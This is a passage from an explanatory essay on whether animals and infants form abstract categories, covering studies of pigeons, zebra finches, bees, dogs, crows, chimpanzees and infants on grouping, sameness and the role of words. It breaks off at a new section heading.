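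The total amount of food cannot explain this, because over many sessions both sets brought food equally often. Soto and Wasserman's learning rule cannot explain it on its own either. Both sets contained trees, so the features trees share could not help the birds tell the sets apart. The rule also changes only the weights of elements in the picture the bird is seeing, so a bird that learned only by this rule would have to see each picture again after every reversal before it could respond correctly. Vaughan's pigeons must also have learned which pictures changed together.

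The birds might have learned separate links between pairs of pictures, so that food for one predicted food for another, but even a set of 20 pictures contains 190 pairs. More simply, the first few outcomes of a session might have switched the bird between two sets of habits, as the coloured backgrounds did in Turner and Wasserman's task. On either account, the pictures belonged together because they shared an outcome.

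But the pigeons kept the same sets even when a reversal made them switch their responses. The reversal changed what counted as success, which is close to the version of the second test proposed for networks. The pigeons only partly pass, because the rewards always changed for a whole set at once and never gave them a reason to redraw it. They also could not tell from an unfamiliar photograph of a tree which set it belonged to, so groups like these cannot pass the first test, transfer to new instances.

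### Sharing a new response

When two things that do not look alike have shared a response or outcome, a new response learned for one can spread to the other. Psychologists call this secondary generalisation. Wasserman, DeVolder and Coppage studied it with photographs in 1992. For example, a pigeon might learn to peck one key for both people and flowers, and another for both cars and chairs. The experimenter then teaches it new keys for people and cars only. If the bird treats people and flowers as one group, it should peck the new key for people when it sees flowers too, without being trained to. Zentall and colleagues cite this work as evidence that birds can form broad categories from several narrower ones.

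A simpler experiment by Urcuioli, Zentall and others (1989) used the same logic with colours and lines. On each trial, a pigeon saw one stimulus and then chose between two others.

| Stage | Pigeon sees | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| First training | Red or vertical lines | Circle |
| First training | Green or horizontal lines | Dot |
| Second training | Red | Blue |
| Second training | Green | White |
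| Test | Vertical lines | Blue, if the bird groups them with red |
| Test | Horizontal lines | White, if the bird groups them with green |

Most of the pigeons treated the lines much like the colours they had been grouped with. Urcuioli's explanation was that, after the first stage, red and vertical lines both make the bird intend to choose the circle. Red still produces this intention in the second stage, where the food links it to blue. At the test, the vertical lines produce the same intention, which now leads to blue. This explanation fits the finding that transfer usually fails when the first stage links one stimulus to two choices rather than two stimuli to one, since the stimuli then share no response through which the new learning could transfer.

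Zentall, Sherburne and Urcuioli (1995) tested whether pigeons instead remember one member of a group when they see another. They used the fact that pigeons remember food differently from colours. When a pigeon has to report after a delay whether it was given food, its accuracy after food falls quickly, often to below chance, while its accuracy after no food stays high. The bird seems to choose "food" only if it remembers food, and otherwise chooses "no food" by default. When it has to report whether it saw red or green, its accuracy normally declines gradually for both.

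The experimenters made the same choice correct after red as after food, and the same choice correct after green as after no food. Accuracy after red now fell steeply, while accuracy after green stayed high. Zentall and colleagues conclude that the pigeons remembered red as food and green as the absence of food. If so, the birds used one representation for both members of each group. But the results would look the same if the birds stored an intention to make the choice shared by red and food, and made the other choice when they had no such intention. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against Urcuioli's explanation than it first appears.

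A grouping formed through a common response may still be a category, since people's categories can form in similar ways. People probably learn what counts as food partly by eating it. It matters more whether the animal can use the group for anything besides the response that created it. The pigeons did this to a small degree when they learned a new choice for some members of a group and then applied it to others. However, if Urcuioli is right, they could do so only because the old response came to mind first.

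### Food, tools and kinds of animal

The category of food can gain new members, unlike Vaughan's sets. Savage-Rumbaugh and others (1980) taught three chimpanzees to label an orange, bread and bean-cake as food, and a stick, a key and money as tools. Two of the chimpanzees then labelled new objects correctly. Zentall and colleagues acknowledge that the foods may have looked more like one another than like the tools. The chimpanzees had also learned labels, so their success does not show what an animal can do without labels.

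Baboons are therefore a better case. Bovet and Vauclair studied whether they can sort food from things that are not food. In 2008, Zentall and colleagues wrote that only baboons and apes had so far sorted new objects by their function. A common response is again an obvious explanation, because baboons eat all the foods they know. But a baboon that sorts an apple for a reward is not eating it, and still has to treat it like other edible things. This goes further than the pigeons' groups, whose members shared only a response that the experimenters had created. The main doubt is that the baboons may have sorted by appearance, since many foods share colours and textures that keys and padlocks lack.

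Photographs of animals raise the same doubt. Jennifer Vonk has tested whether orangutans and a gorilla can match photographs by biological class, for example by choosing another bird rather than a fish after seeing a bird. In this task, apes cannot tell the classes apart by reward or response, because every correct match brings the same reward and the correct picture changes from trial to trial. But birds share beaks and feathers, and fish share fins and scales, so apes could match many of the pictures by these parts, as Mandler's critics suppose infants do.

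### Calls that zebra finches confuse

Animals in the wild can form such groups without training by experimenters. Zebra finches, which are small songbirds, make 11 types of call, according to Julie Elie of the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 she, Frédéric Theunissen and colleagues reported an experiment on whether finches group these calls by sound or by use. According to Sanders's account for the university, the birds heard several hundred calls in random order, drawn from about 8,000 recorded from more than 30 birds. One type of call led to seeds, and a finch could peck a button to skip the others.

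The finches were very good at this, but they sometimes confused two calls they use to keep in contact, a soft "tet" for companions nearby and a loud call for those out of sight, although the two sound quite different. They seldom confused the "tet" with an alarm call that sounds much like it. Across the repertoire, the birds confused calls with similar uses more often than calls with similar sounds. Elie calls this "proof that they have this mental representation of the meaning", since otherwise the birds would have no reason to make such errors.

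Shared responses and outcomes are another possible reason. Kaiser and others (1997), whose work Zentall and colleagues review, first taught pigeons to make the same choice after two different stimuli, such as red and vertical lines. The pigeons were then slower to learn that only one of these stimuli brought food than they were with two stimuli that had led to different choices. Finches answer both contact calls and hear both from their companions, so years of shared responses and outcomes could also have made the calls harder to treat differently. The birds would still be grouping the calls by use rather than sound, but they would not need to think of what the calls mean.

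How much this alternative weakens Elie's claim depends on what counts as meaning. Salis, Martin and Girard-Buttoz (2025), in *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences*, discuss a proposal that a call's meaning is the set of circumstances that accompany it more often than chance. By that definition, a finch that groups calls by shared circumstances is grouping them by meaning. Theunissen goes further and says that the birds understand what they are saying, but the confusions alone do not establish this.

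In The Indian Express' *Scientist wins Rs 95-lakh prize for decoding bird calls*, the animal-cognition researcher Antonio Jose Osuna Mascaró concludes more cautiously that the birds' perception reflects "something about what those calls are used for". He considers the birds' mistakes the strongest result because they differ from those of a computer program that classified the calls by sound. Even this conclusion assumes that the program measured similarity roughly as finches hear it. If finches rely on features of sound that the program gave little weight, the two contact calls may sound more alike to them than the analysis suggests.

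Still, the finch results address one worry about the pigeon experiments, in which the experimenters' rewards created the groups. The finches grouped the calls even though the rewards discouraged it, since a finch that mistook one contact call for the other lost time or seeds.

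## Recognising same and different

The zebra finches grouped calls that sound different but have similar uses. Matching pairs, such as two ducks and two cups, can be alike only in that the items within each pair match, even if the pairs have no use in common.

The learning rule that explains much of the pigeons' sorting fails here. Suppose a pigeon gets food when it sees two ducks or two cups, but not when it sees a duck with a cup. In Soto and Wasserman's model, the bird adds up the weights of everything in view. If a duck has weight *a* and a cup has weight *b*, its predictions of food are:

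- two ducks: 2*a*
- two cups: 2*b*
- a duck and a cup: *a* + *b*

The prediction for the mixed pair is always the average of the predictions for the two matching pairs, so the bird cannot expect both matching pairs to bring more food than the mixed one does. It could solve the problem by giving each whole pair its own weight, but that would not help it with a new pair, such as two shoes.

### Matching items and matching pairs

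Gentner (2021) compares species on three tasks associated with the psychologist David Premack.

| Task | Example trial | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Match-to-sample | A duck, then a choice between a duck and a cup | The duck |
| Same–different | Two ducks, or a duck and a cup | One response for the matching pair, another for the mixed pair |
| Relational match-to-sample | Two ducks, then a choice between two cups and a shoe with a ball | The two cups |

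In the relational task, neither choice contains anything from the sample. The animal has to recognise that the two ducks in the sample match, that the two cups in one choice match, and that the pairs are alike in this way. If the sample were two different objects, the correct choice would be the shoe and the ball.

An animal can pass match-to-sample in training without comparing anything. Katz, Wright and Bodily (2007), in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, describe how Wright tested this with cartoons of an apple, a duck and some grapes. Three cartoons allow 12 displays, because each of the three samples can appear with either of two wrong answers, and the right answer can be on either side. Wright trained pigeons on six of these. If the birds had learned rules such as "after a duck, peck the duck", they should also have succeeded on the other six, and if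 they had learned to compare, they should have succeeded with cartoons they had never seen.

Pigeons that pecked the sample once or not at all before choosing failed both tests, so they had apparently memorised the six displays as whole pictures. Pigeons that had to peck the sample 20 times did as well with new cartoons as with the old ones.

The number of training pictures matters too. Gjinaj, Dadda and Miletto Petrazzini (2025), in *Visual Discrimination Task in Guppies Using a Simultaneous Matching-to-Sample Procedure*, describe an earlier experiment in which one group of pigeons trained with two pictures and another with 152. The first group learned in about 1,200 trials and the second in about 27,000, but only the second could match new pictures.

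Gjinaj and colleagues' experiments with guppies show why the test with new pictures is necessary. The fish learned to match two colours, two shapes or a set of 12 shapes, and did particularly well with the 12. The researchers see this as a strong ability to abstract. But each of the 12 shapes returned as the sample every day for 20 days, and no test with new shapes followed the training, so the fish may have memorised what to do with each shape. The researchers also cite a study of cleaner fish, which is more convincing because it used 400 shapes and showed each only once. Those fish performed above chance within 200 trials.

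### Dogs that learned the pairs

In *Same-different learning of odour stimuli in dogs*, Ricci-Bonot, Duncan and colleagues (2026) gave dogs two pots to sniff at once. One dog had to lie down if the smells were the same and sit if they were different, while others used actions such as stepping onto a mat. The training smells came from ten household items, including paprika, oregano and coffee, each in a weak and a strong version.

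The researchers recruited 16 dogs, and ten began formal training. Five reached the required average of seven correct responses out of ten, after 14 to 25 blocks of ten trials. One of them did not regain that level after a pilot test, which left four dogs for the main test with new smells.

The new smells were single chemicals, such as alcohols. When both pots contained the same chemical, the dogs did not answer "same" more often than chance. In one of the two series of chemicals, they did so less often than chance, which might mean they treated unfamiliar smells as different.

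The dogs may have memorised the training pairs, but Ricci-Bonot and colleagues consider this less likely, because the dogs learned no faster with smells that appeared only in matching pairs or only in mixed ones. They suggest that the task may have overloaded the dogs, or that pure chemicals may be too unlike household smells. The pigeon results suggest that ten items may also have been too few to make comparing easier than memorising.

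Dogs in an earlier match-to-sample study did apply what they had learned to new smells, but match-to-sample is an easier task because a dog can choose whichever pot smells closer to the sample.

### Honeybees and ducklings

Martin Giurfa and colleagues published the best-known insect experiment in 2001. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews it alongside later work. Each honey bee flew into a Y-shaped maze, passed a sample at the entrance, such as a blue disc, and then chose between a blue and a yellow disc at the ends of the two arms. The matching disc led to sugar water. Over 60 trials the sample alternated between blue and yellow, so neither colour was always right.

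When the bees then saw black-and-white gratings for the first time, they chose the one with the same orientation as the sample, vertical or horizontal. Bees trained with gratings matched colours in the same way. Other bees transferred the matching rule from smells to colours, and still others learned to choose the stimulus that did not match the sample.

The bees were correct about 75 per cent of the time throughout, according to Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018) in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain*. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* calls this transfer perfect, which is right only in the sense that the bees lost no accuracy with the new stimuli.

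These bees pass the first of the five tests, transfer to new instances. The bees that moved from smells to colours also seem to pass the third, membership despite differing appearance, because smells have no visual appearance. Oddly, they managed this after training with two stimuli, while pigeons trained with two pictures did not. The bees may have been using some general reaction to repetition, which would not need many examples.

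Cope and colleagues built a model of the bee brain that works this way. It relies on cells in the mushroom bodies, a part of the insect brain that combines information from several senses. When a bee meets the same stimulus again, these cells respond up to 50 per cent less strongly. The model uses this in three steps:

1. The sample at the entrance weakens the cells' later response to the same stimulus.
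2. Another neuron adds up the cells' activity and fires only if the total is high, so it fires for the stimulus that the bee has not just seen.
3. This neuron inhibits the cells that make the bee approach. Training to choose the match strengthens the inhibition, and training to choose the non-match weakens it.

The stimulus cannot be identified from the total, so what the model learns from colours also applies to gratings. The model reproduced both the bees' learning and their transfer. A bee that worked this way would need to detect only whether each stimulus was fresh, without representing a relation between two stimuli.

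Two findings in Giurfa's review are hard to reconcile with this model. Bees remember the sample for only about five seconds, but the weakened response lasts for several minutes, so bees that relied on it should manage much longer delays. Bees have also learned to match displays by number, choosing three items after seeing three even though the items differed in colour, shape and position. The correct display shared only its number of items with the one the bee had just seen, so the model would need cells that respond to number to explain this result.

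Giurfa welcomes a model of the bee brain that reproduces the results, because he takes it to show that a simple brain can support a concept. He argues that bees use concepts of sameness and difference, whatever the nature of their conceptual knowledge. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a concept. The results show that a bee can apply the rule "choose what you just saw" to new stimuli, even ones perceived through a different sense, but they don't show whether it represents the relation separately from the stimuli.

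Newly hatched ducklings soon learn, without rewards, to follow a moving thing they see early in life, usually their mother. This is called imprinting. Martinho and Kacelnik (2016) briefly showed ducklings a pair of moving objects that were either the same or different in shape or colour. The ducklings later preferred to follow pairs of new objects with the same relation as the first pair. Rewards cannot have created this grouping, because the ducklings received none. But they may have recognised whether the two objects matched, or they may only have remembered how uniform the pair looked.

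### The variability of a display

Edward Wasserman and Michael Young worked out this second possibility for pigeons. They proposed that the birds respond to how varied a display is, and measured variety by entropy, a quantity from information theory:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the proportion of the display that one kind of icon makes up, and the sum runs over all the kinds. If a display has 16 identical icons, there is only one kind, with *p* = 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so *H* is 0 bits. If all 16 icons are different, each has *p* = 1/16, and log₂(1/16) is −4. Each kind therefore adds 4/16 of a bit, and the total is 4 bits.

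| Display | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 16 identical icons | 0 |
| 15 identical icons and 1 odd one | 0.34 |
| 8 identical icons and 8 different ones | 2.5 |
| 16 different icons | 4 |
| 2 identical icons | 0 |
| 2 different icons | 1 |

Young and Wasserman trained pigeons to give one response to 16 identical icons and another to 16 different ones, then showed them displays that mixed identical and different icons. The birds answered "different" less often as the entropy, a measure of variety, fell. When the displays shrank to two icons, the birds performed at chance in one study and answered "same" in another. Entropy explains why they would answer "same", since two different icons have 1 bit of entropy, which is closer to the 0 bits of the "same" displays they were trained on than to the 4 bits of the "different" ones.

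If this is what the pigeons had learned, they judged how varied a display was without treating all-same displays as a separate category. People draw the line at exactly 0 bits, where all the icons match, because a single odd icon means the display is no longer all the same. Hochmann (2022), in *Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy*, reports that older children and adults spontaneously divide displays of 16 pictures this way, but animals and children under four do not.

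Entropy does not explain every result with large displays. In an experiment by Cook, Katz and Cavoto, pigeons had to report whether a display contained one odd item. Their accuracy was 81.5 per cent with six items, 78.3 per cent with four and 74.7 per cent with three. But one odd item among six gives an entropy of 0.65 bits, and one among three gives 0.92. So the smaller displays were further from 0 bits and should have been easier for birds that relied on entropy. Katz and colleagues think the odd item stood out less in a smaller group.

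Some researchers prefer to test animals with two pictures because then there is no odd one out. In one such task, the animal saw one picture above another, with a white rectangle beside the lower one. It had to choose the lower picture if the two were the same and the rectangle if they were different. Training began with eight pictures, and the experimenters kept adding more. Monkeys did as well with new pictures as with familiar ones after training with 128 pictures, and pigeons did so after training with 256. Another group of pigeons continued with the original eight and never transferred what they had learned to new pictures.

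With pairs, entropy is hardly a rival explanation, because a pair has an entropy of 1 bit if the items differ and 0 if they match. An animal that can tell these values apart has detected whether the items differ. The birds trained with only eight pictures did not transfer what they had learned to new pairs, which counts against the idea that animals sense variety directly, as they sense brightness, without comparing the items. If they sensed it this way, these birds would presumably have sensed the variety of new pairs too.

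This explanation works even less well for match-to-sample. A display with two apples and a duck has an entropy of 0.92 bits whichever side the matching apple is on, so the animal can't use the variety of the whole display to choose where to peck.

### Matching one relation to another

Animals find relational match-to-sample much harder. *Prelinguistic Relational Concepts* (Ferry, Hespos and Gentner, 2015) cites a study in which only six of 29 baboons learned the task, after an average of 21,000 trials. Four-year-olds succeed in eight trials without feedback.

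Hooded crows tested by Smirnova and colleagues in 2015 did better than the baboons. The experimenters trained two crows to match single items, then gave them pairs to match by whether the two items in each pair were the same or different. The crows chose correctly without any training on relations. Their earlier training in matching items by colour, shape or number may have taught them to look for whatever the sample and a choice have in common.

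The crows could have matched the pairs by variety, choosing a pair with 0 bits of variety after a sample with 0 bits. A crow that did this would still have separated the relation from the items, because its internal state would be the same for two ducks and two cups and would represent neither ducks nor cups. But it might register the relation as an amount of variety rather than as a distinct category.

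The crows' success is also evidence against the view that relational matching requires language. Two birds are a very small sample, but one exception would be enough to refute the claim that no animal without words can match relations. The crows had plenty of practice at matching, though, so their success doesn't show that animals do this without training.

### Infants and pairs of toys

Researchers can also use looking times to test whether infants recognise sameness. A much-cited study from 1991 suggested that seven-month-olds do so after seeing a single pair. Ferry and colleagues tried to repeat this result with 26 infants aged seven or nine months. Some infants saw two identical toys, such as two fish, and others saw two different toys. They looked at their pair for 40 seconds in total, and then saw a new matching pair beside a new mixed pair. The infants showed no preference for either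 pair.

In a second experiment, 64 infants saw four pairs of toys, either all matching or all mixed, with some pairs repeated. They then saw further pairs one at a time, and 49 of them looked longer at the new relation. On average, the infants looked at the new relation for 18.3 seconds and the familiar one for 14.5 seconds. They also made the distinction when the toys were completely new to them, so they passed the first and third tests.

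Before the experiment, the researchers held up some of the toys one at a time in a playroom and drew the infants' attention to them. This caused the infants to fail when those toys later appeared in test pairs; they looked about equally at matching and mixed pairs. But they succeeded if the toys had also appeared in the four pairs before the test.

Ferry and colleagues conclude that infants discover sameness by comparing examples rather than starting with a ready-made idea of it, and that attention to individual objects makes this harder. They admit that infants who saw four pairs also had more chances to notice a relation they could already represent. In *Comparison within pairs promotes analogical abstraction in three-month-olds*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues used the same kind of test with three-month-olds, long before infants understand words.

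Infants who become bored with mixed pairs could look longer at a matching pair because it is the first in which anything repeats. Their success with mixed pairs therefore doesn't require them to represent difference as well as sameness.

Shivaram (2026) examines why three-year-olds fail relational match-to-sample without special support, although infants can already distinguish matching pairs from mixed ones. A reviewer of that work suggested that infants might notice only a pair's entropy, or how varied it is. This would explain the infants' success but not the older children's failure, because a child who noticed only variety could still match two identical ducks with two identical cups.

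### Six experiments with syllables

Hochmann proposes a different solution, which depends on how infants represent sameness. He tested 192 infants, mostly 10 to 12 months old, in six experiments with 32 infants each. The infants heard strings of syllables such as "ba ba ba ba" while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when an infant is surprised. The syllables changed from one string to the next, so infants could not learn to expect "ba" itself.

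For half of the infants in each experiment, three quarters of the strings repeated one syllable and a quarter contained an odd one, as in "lo lo lo me". The other half, the control group, heard equal numbers of both kinds. Any infant might react to the sudden change from "lo" to "me", but if infants reacted more strongly when odd strings were rare, they must have come to expect repetition. In this table, A stands for the repeated syllable and B for the odd one.

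| Repeating strings | Odd string | Evidence that infants expected repetition |
|---|---|---|
| AAAA | AAAB | Yes |
| AAAAA | AAAAB | No |
| AAAAAA | AAAAAB | No |
| AAAAAA | AAABAA | Yes |
| AAA, AAAA or AAAAA | AAAB | No |
| AA, AAA or AAAA | AAB | No |

The infants succeeded only when the odd syllable was one of the first four and the repeating strings were all the same length. With six syllables, their pupils widened at an odd final syllable, but the control group's pupils widened just as much, so the sudden change alone could explain the response.

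Entropy cannot explain this pattern. AAAAAB and AAABAA both have an entropy of 0.65 bits, but only AAABAA violated infants' expectations. In the last experiment, the repeating strings had 0 bits whatever their length, and AAB had 0.92, so infants who tracked entropy should have found that experiment easy. A rule that each syllable repeats the one before would also have worked at every length, so the infants apparently weren't using that either.

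### A repeated variable or a symbol

Hochmann proposes that infants represent two matching things as (*X* *X*), where *X* is a variable that can stand for a duck on one occasion and a cup on another. Four matching syllables would be (*X* *X* *X* *X*), and the infant has to keep every *X* in mind. Infants of this age can hold about three or four items in memory, which would explain why they fail with five. The format also ties sameness to a particular number of items, so the representations of two and three matching syllables share no part that means "same".

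He thinks adults have a separate symbol for the relation. They can represent *S*(*X*, *Y*), meaning that *X* is the same as *Y*, and can combine *S* with other ideas to form "all the same". This ability is close to what the fourth test, recombination, requires. The infants' format would fail that test because the relation cannot be detached from the items.

The difference also predicts that learners without the symbol *S* should fail relational match-to-sample. An infant can use (*X* *X*) for two ducks and then again for two cups, which is enough to lose interest in matching pairs. But *X* can have only one value at a time, so it cannot stand for both ducks and cups when both pairs are in view. The infant might represent the cups as (*Y* *Y*), but it would still need something to mark the two patterns as alike. A child with *S* can assign it to both pairs and match *S* to *S*.

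The evidence for a limit at four is less firm than the table suggests. When odd strings were rare, infants' pupils were wider for the odd strings than for the repeating ones by 0.040 millimetres with four syllables, 0.025 with five and 0.033 with six. The corresponding differences in the control groups varied more, at −0.030, 0.012 and 0.032 millimetres. Much of the contrast between four syllables and the longer strings therefore comes from an unexpected result in the four-syllable control group, whose pupils were wider for AAAA than for AAAB.

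The overall test of whether the number of syllables mattered was also ambiguous. It was just significant (*p* = 0.047), but a Bayesian analysis of the same data favoured no effect. Direct comparisons gave only moderate support for a difference between four syllables and five or six. The success with AAABAA is clearer, because the control group there showed almost no reaction, but it is evidence that the infants could handle four syllables, not that they couldn't handle more.

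Hochmann acknowledges that the infants may instead have failed with varying lengths because the changes in length distracted them. He also considers whether infants may have the symbol *S* but lack the idea of "all". They would then represent AA as *S*, AAA as *SS* and AAAA as *SSS*. He argues that such infants would come to expect *S* and would be surprised by AAB.

But AAB contains an *S* too, in its first two syllables, so an infant who expected *S* only somewhere in the string would not be surprised by it. To be surprised, the infant would have to expect *S* at every step, which is close to having the idea of "all". The syllable experiments therefore fit an infant with *S* but no "all" about as well as they fit an infant with only (*X* *X*).

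Hochmann's main remaining evidence against *S* is the later failure at relational match-to-sample. He points out that the task does not involve "all", so children who had *S* should pass. However, a child might have *S* and not think of using it. Hochmann mentions that learning the word "same" may just make the relation more noticeable, and in the playroom experiment, a little attention to single toys was enough to hide infants' sensitivity to sameness. Ferry and colleagues also report that three-year-olds who saw one example of a spatial pattern chose another picture with that pattern 2 per cent of the time, while those who compared two examples chose it 57 per cent of the time.

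The case that infants recognise sameness is therefore stronger than the case that they lack a symbol for it. But Hochmann's account has the advantage of explaining both the infants' successes and the older children's failures without assuming an ability that the children never use.

His account also suggests that a learned response could take the place of *S*. Infants can learn to give the same response to any matching pair. If two ducks and two cups both prompted that response, a child could use it to match the pairs, much as pigeons may have linked red to vertical lines through a shared choice. A plastic token could serve the same purpose, and chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" succeeded at relational matching.

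## What words add, and what remains without them

The chimpanzees' tokens are one kind of label. Researchers can test what labels add by giving them to learners who have none, such as chimpanzees and young infants, or by studying adults who have lost theirs. The earliest effects appear in infants too young to know any words.

### Speech, tones and lemur calls

The psychologist Sandra Waxman and her colleagues add sound to the looking-time method. An infant sees eight line drawings of dinosaurs for 20 seconds each and hears a short recording with each one. The infant then sees a new dinosaur beside a fish, in silence. Other infants start with drawings of fish instead.

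*Infants' advances in speech perception shape their earliest links between language and cognition* (Perszyk and Waxman, 2019) summarises the group's earlier results. Infants as young as three months distinguished the two test pictures if they had heard speech, but not if they had heard tones or speech played backwards. Lemur calls also helped at three and four months, but no longer did by six months. *Birdsong fails to support object categorization in human infants*, which found that birdsong does not help, points out that experience alone cannot explain the effect of lemur calls, because young infants have almost never heard a lemur.

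Three-month-olds do not yet pick out single words and connect them with pictures, so the speech cannot have worked as a name. The language also mattered. Perszyk and Waxman tested infants about four months old from English-speaking surroundings, playing German to 31 of them and Cantonese to 38. The German group spent 59 per cent of the test looking at the new kind of animal and the Cantonese group 51 per cent, where 50 would mean no preference. German, unlike Cantonese, has a rhythm similar to that of English.

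The difference between the groups was modest, and the researchers had excluded six infants from the German group and one from the Cantonese group because their scores were far from the average. They also count a preference for either picture as success. When they hear English, three-month-olds look longer at the familiar kind and four-month-olds at the new one, but infants of both ages preferred the new one when they heard German. Perszyk and Waxman suspect that infants put more effort into listening to their own language, which leaves less for the pictures, but they haven't tested this yet.

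### Why a sound might help

One explanation is that infants treat some sounds as communication and look for what the speaker might mean. The best evidence comes from beeps, which normally do not help infants form categories. *The nature of label-induced categories* (Pomiechowska, Takács and colleagues, 2024) describes work in which infants used beeps to form a category after they had seen one adult reply to another in beeps. The beeps had not changed, so the infants must have learned something about how they are used. Lemur calls fit this explanation less easily, unless very young infants respond to anything that sounds enough like a voice.

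A label might instead be one more feature that the objects share. The card at (5, 5) was about 4.2 units from the nearest member of each trio. Suppose each card also has a score for its accompanying sound, 0 for the small pale trio and 5 for the large dark one. If the middle card comes with the first sound, its distance from (2, 2) is still √18, or about 4.2, but its distance from (8, 8) rises to √(18 + 25), or about 6.6. The card is now closer to the small pale trio than to the large dark one, without any added border or symbol.

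This could explain why infants who hear names divide a continuous series of blended pictures into two groups, a finding Pomiechowska and colleagues also review. Gauker would expect that result too, since the words supply a division that the pictures lack. But a tone that accompanies every dinosaur is also a shared feature, so the first explanation is incomplete without a reason why tones don't help infants group the dinosaurs.

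The psychologists Christopher Robinson and Vladimir Sloutsky argue that unfamiliar sounds distract infants from what they see. If so, speech might only appear to help because it distracts them less than tones do. Quinn's infants, who were the same age as Waxman's, grouped photographs of cats in silence, so infants do not need speech to form a category. Distraction could also explain why Cantonese helped less than German. However, lemur calls are at least as unfamiliar as Cantonese, and the infants who heard Cantonese looked at the first eight pictures for as long as those who heard German. Showing infants the same drawings in silence would be a more direct test. If sounds only distract, these infants should do at least as well as those who hear speech.

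The results with lemur calls are evidence against the distraction explanation, and those with beeps support the communication explanation, at least in somewhat older infants. Whichever explanation is right, the sounds only helped infants group animals that already looked alike.

### Objects that share only a name

Pomiechowska and colleagues removed this shared appearance. An experimenter showed nine-month-olds six unfamiliar objects for a minute each, calling three of them "tacok" and three "bitye", invented words that sound like Hungarian, the infants' own language. The researchers assigned the objects to the names at random for each infant, so no visible feature united the three objects with the same name.

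The infants then watched photographs of four of the objects, three with one name and one with the other, while the researchers recorded their brain activity with EEG. Each object appeared a quarter of the time, so none should seem unusual to an infant who saw them as four unrelated objects. But an infant who had grouped them by name would see one category in three quarters of the pictures and the other in only a quarter.

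The researchers measured a brain rhythm that weakens more when something rare appears. It weakened more for the object with the less common name in 12 of 14 infants, and in 18 of 20 in a repeat of the experiment. The statistical evidence was borderline the first time and much clearer the second. Adults who had learned the same names on a computer showed a similar effect.

Pomiechowska and colleagues conclude that the infants' categories contained a marker, or symbol, because the objects had nothing else in common. They leave open whether this marker was the word. Infants seem to call up the names of things they see only from about 18 months, which suggests that the marker was not the word. They also allow that naming may have made the infants' representations of the three objects more similar. Gauker could then explain the result without a symbol, as with the staplers.

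Another possibility is that the infants grouped the objects by when they saw them, because the experimenter showed all three objects with one name before any with the other. Neither experiment included infants who saw the objects in this order without names. Order can't explain the adults' results, because the adults saw the objects in random order.

If the names did create the groups, the infants passed the third test, membership despite differing appearance, much as Vaughan's pigeons did, but with a shared name in place of a shared outcome. Their groups have the same limitation, since the infants could not tell from a new object itself which group it belonged to. Names are more useful to children in their second year. According to the studies that Pomiechowska and colleagues review, children at that age rely more on an object's name than on its appearance to infer what it is for.

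### Nouns and pairs of animals

Names can also help children compare pairs. Zhu (2025), in *Preschoolers Represent Abstract Relations Predicated on Kind Membership*, gave 192 children a version of relational match-to-sample in which the two animals on a card were never identical. The correct match for a card with two different pictures of cats was a card with two frogs, not one with a dog and a cow. Each child had eight practice trials with feedback and eight test trials without it.

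Some children heard a name for each animal during practice, as in "that's a cat and that's a cat". To test whether any repeated word would have the same effect, Zhu showed other children unfamiliar Pokémon characters and described them with either invented nouns ("this one's a dax") or invented adjectives ("this is a daxy one"). The scores below combine practice and test trials, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

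| Words during practice | Age | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 52% |
| Familiar nouns | 3 | 53% |
| Familiar nouns | 4 | 69% |
| Familiar nouns | 5 | 82% |
| Invented nouns | 4 and 5 | 69% |
| Invented adjectives | 4 and 5 | 55% |

Only the children aged four and five who heard nouns did reliably better than chance. Zhu concludes that nouns direct children's attention to kinds, while adjectives do not. Repetition alone cannot explain the difference, since "daxy" was repeated as often as "dax". The adjectives may have made the task harder, though, because a child who hears "daxy" might look for a property that the word describes.

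The nouns cannot have served as symbols for the animals during the test, because the experimenter no longer named anything and every card showed kinds that the child had not yet seen in the game. The children must have learned during practice what to look for. Zhu cites work by Kroupin and Carey in which four-year-olds passed the ordinary version of the task after training that changed what they looked for. This result supports the suspicion that young children can represent sameness before they think of using it to match pairs.

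Zhu also concludes that preschoolers can represent sameness of kind as well as sameness of appearance. The Pokémon are weak evidence for this because the children knew nothing about these creatures, so in the test they could judge whether two were the same kind only by how alike they looked. The experiments are better evidence that children learn from nouns which similarity matters in the game.

### Tokens for sameness

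Zhu's nouns named the animals on the cards, but a label can also stand for a relation, such as "same" or "different". Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997) tested three chimpanzees that had learned to use arbitrary tokens, including tokens for these two relations, but had no other training in language. A fourth chimpanzee, Sarah, had learned a large set of plastic words. The experimenters rewarded every choice so the animals could not learn the answers during the test. All four matched pairs by whether the items in each pair were the same or different, and the three trained only with tokens did as well as Sarah. The experimenters concluded that this ability depends on experience with a symbol that always goes with the same relation, rather than on language as such.

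A chimpanzee that has learned the tokens could match pairs in three steps:

1. It sees two ducks and recalls the token for "same".
2. It looks at the choices. Two cups also bring the token for "same" to mind, while a shoe and a ball bring the token for "different".
3. It chooses the pair whose token matches the one it recalled for the ducks.

The last step is ordinary matching of single items, which many animals can do. The token gives all matching pairs a shared feature that the chimpanzee cannot see in the pairs themselves. The chimpanzee must already be able to detect sameness to learn when the token applies, so the token does not give it that ability.

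The training may also have worked as Zhu's nouns seem to, by teaching the chimpanzees to attend to relations. Smirnova's crows matched pairs after practice with single items and no tokens, so tokens are not necessary for every species. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving some chimpanzees the same amount of practice at comparing objects, but without a separate token for each relation. If tokens matter in themselves, these chimpanzees should do worse at matching pairs than those trained with separate tokens.

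The parrot Alex could also say how two objects matched or differed. Pepperberg showed him two objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?", and he answered with his words for colour, shape or material. For a red wooden triangle and a green wooden triangle, for example, "color" would be the right answer to "What's different?" but the wrong answer to "What's same?" He could do this with objects he had not seen before.

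Alex could not have answered correctly just by sensing how varied the objects were. A red and a green triangle differ in one respect, and so do a red triangle and a red square, but the right answer to "What's different?" is colour for the first pair and shape for the second. Alex had to combine the relation in the question with the property it applied to, for new pairs. This is close to the fourth test, recombination, but he had only three properties to choose from, and his success again depended on spoken labels.

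### Sorting after losing words

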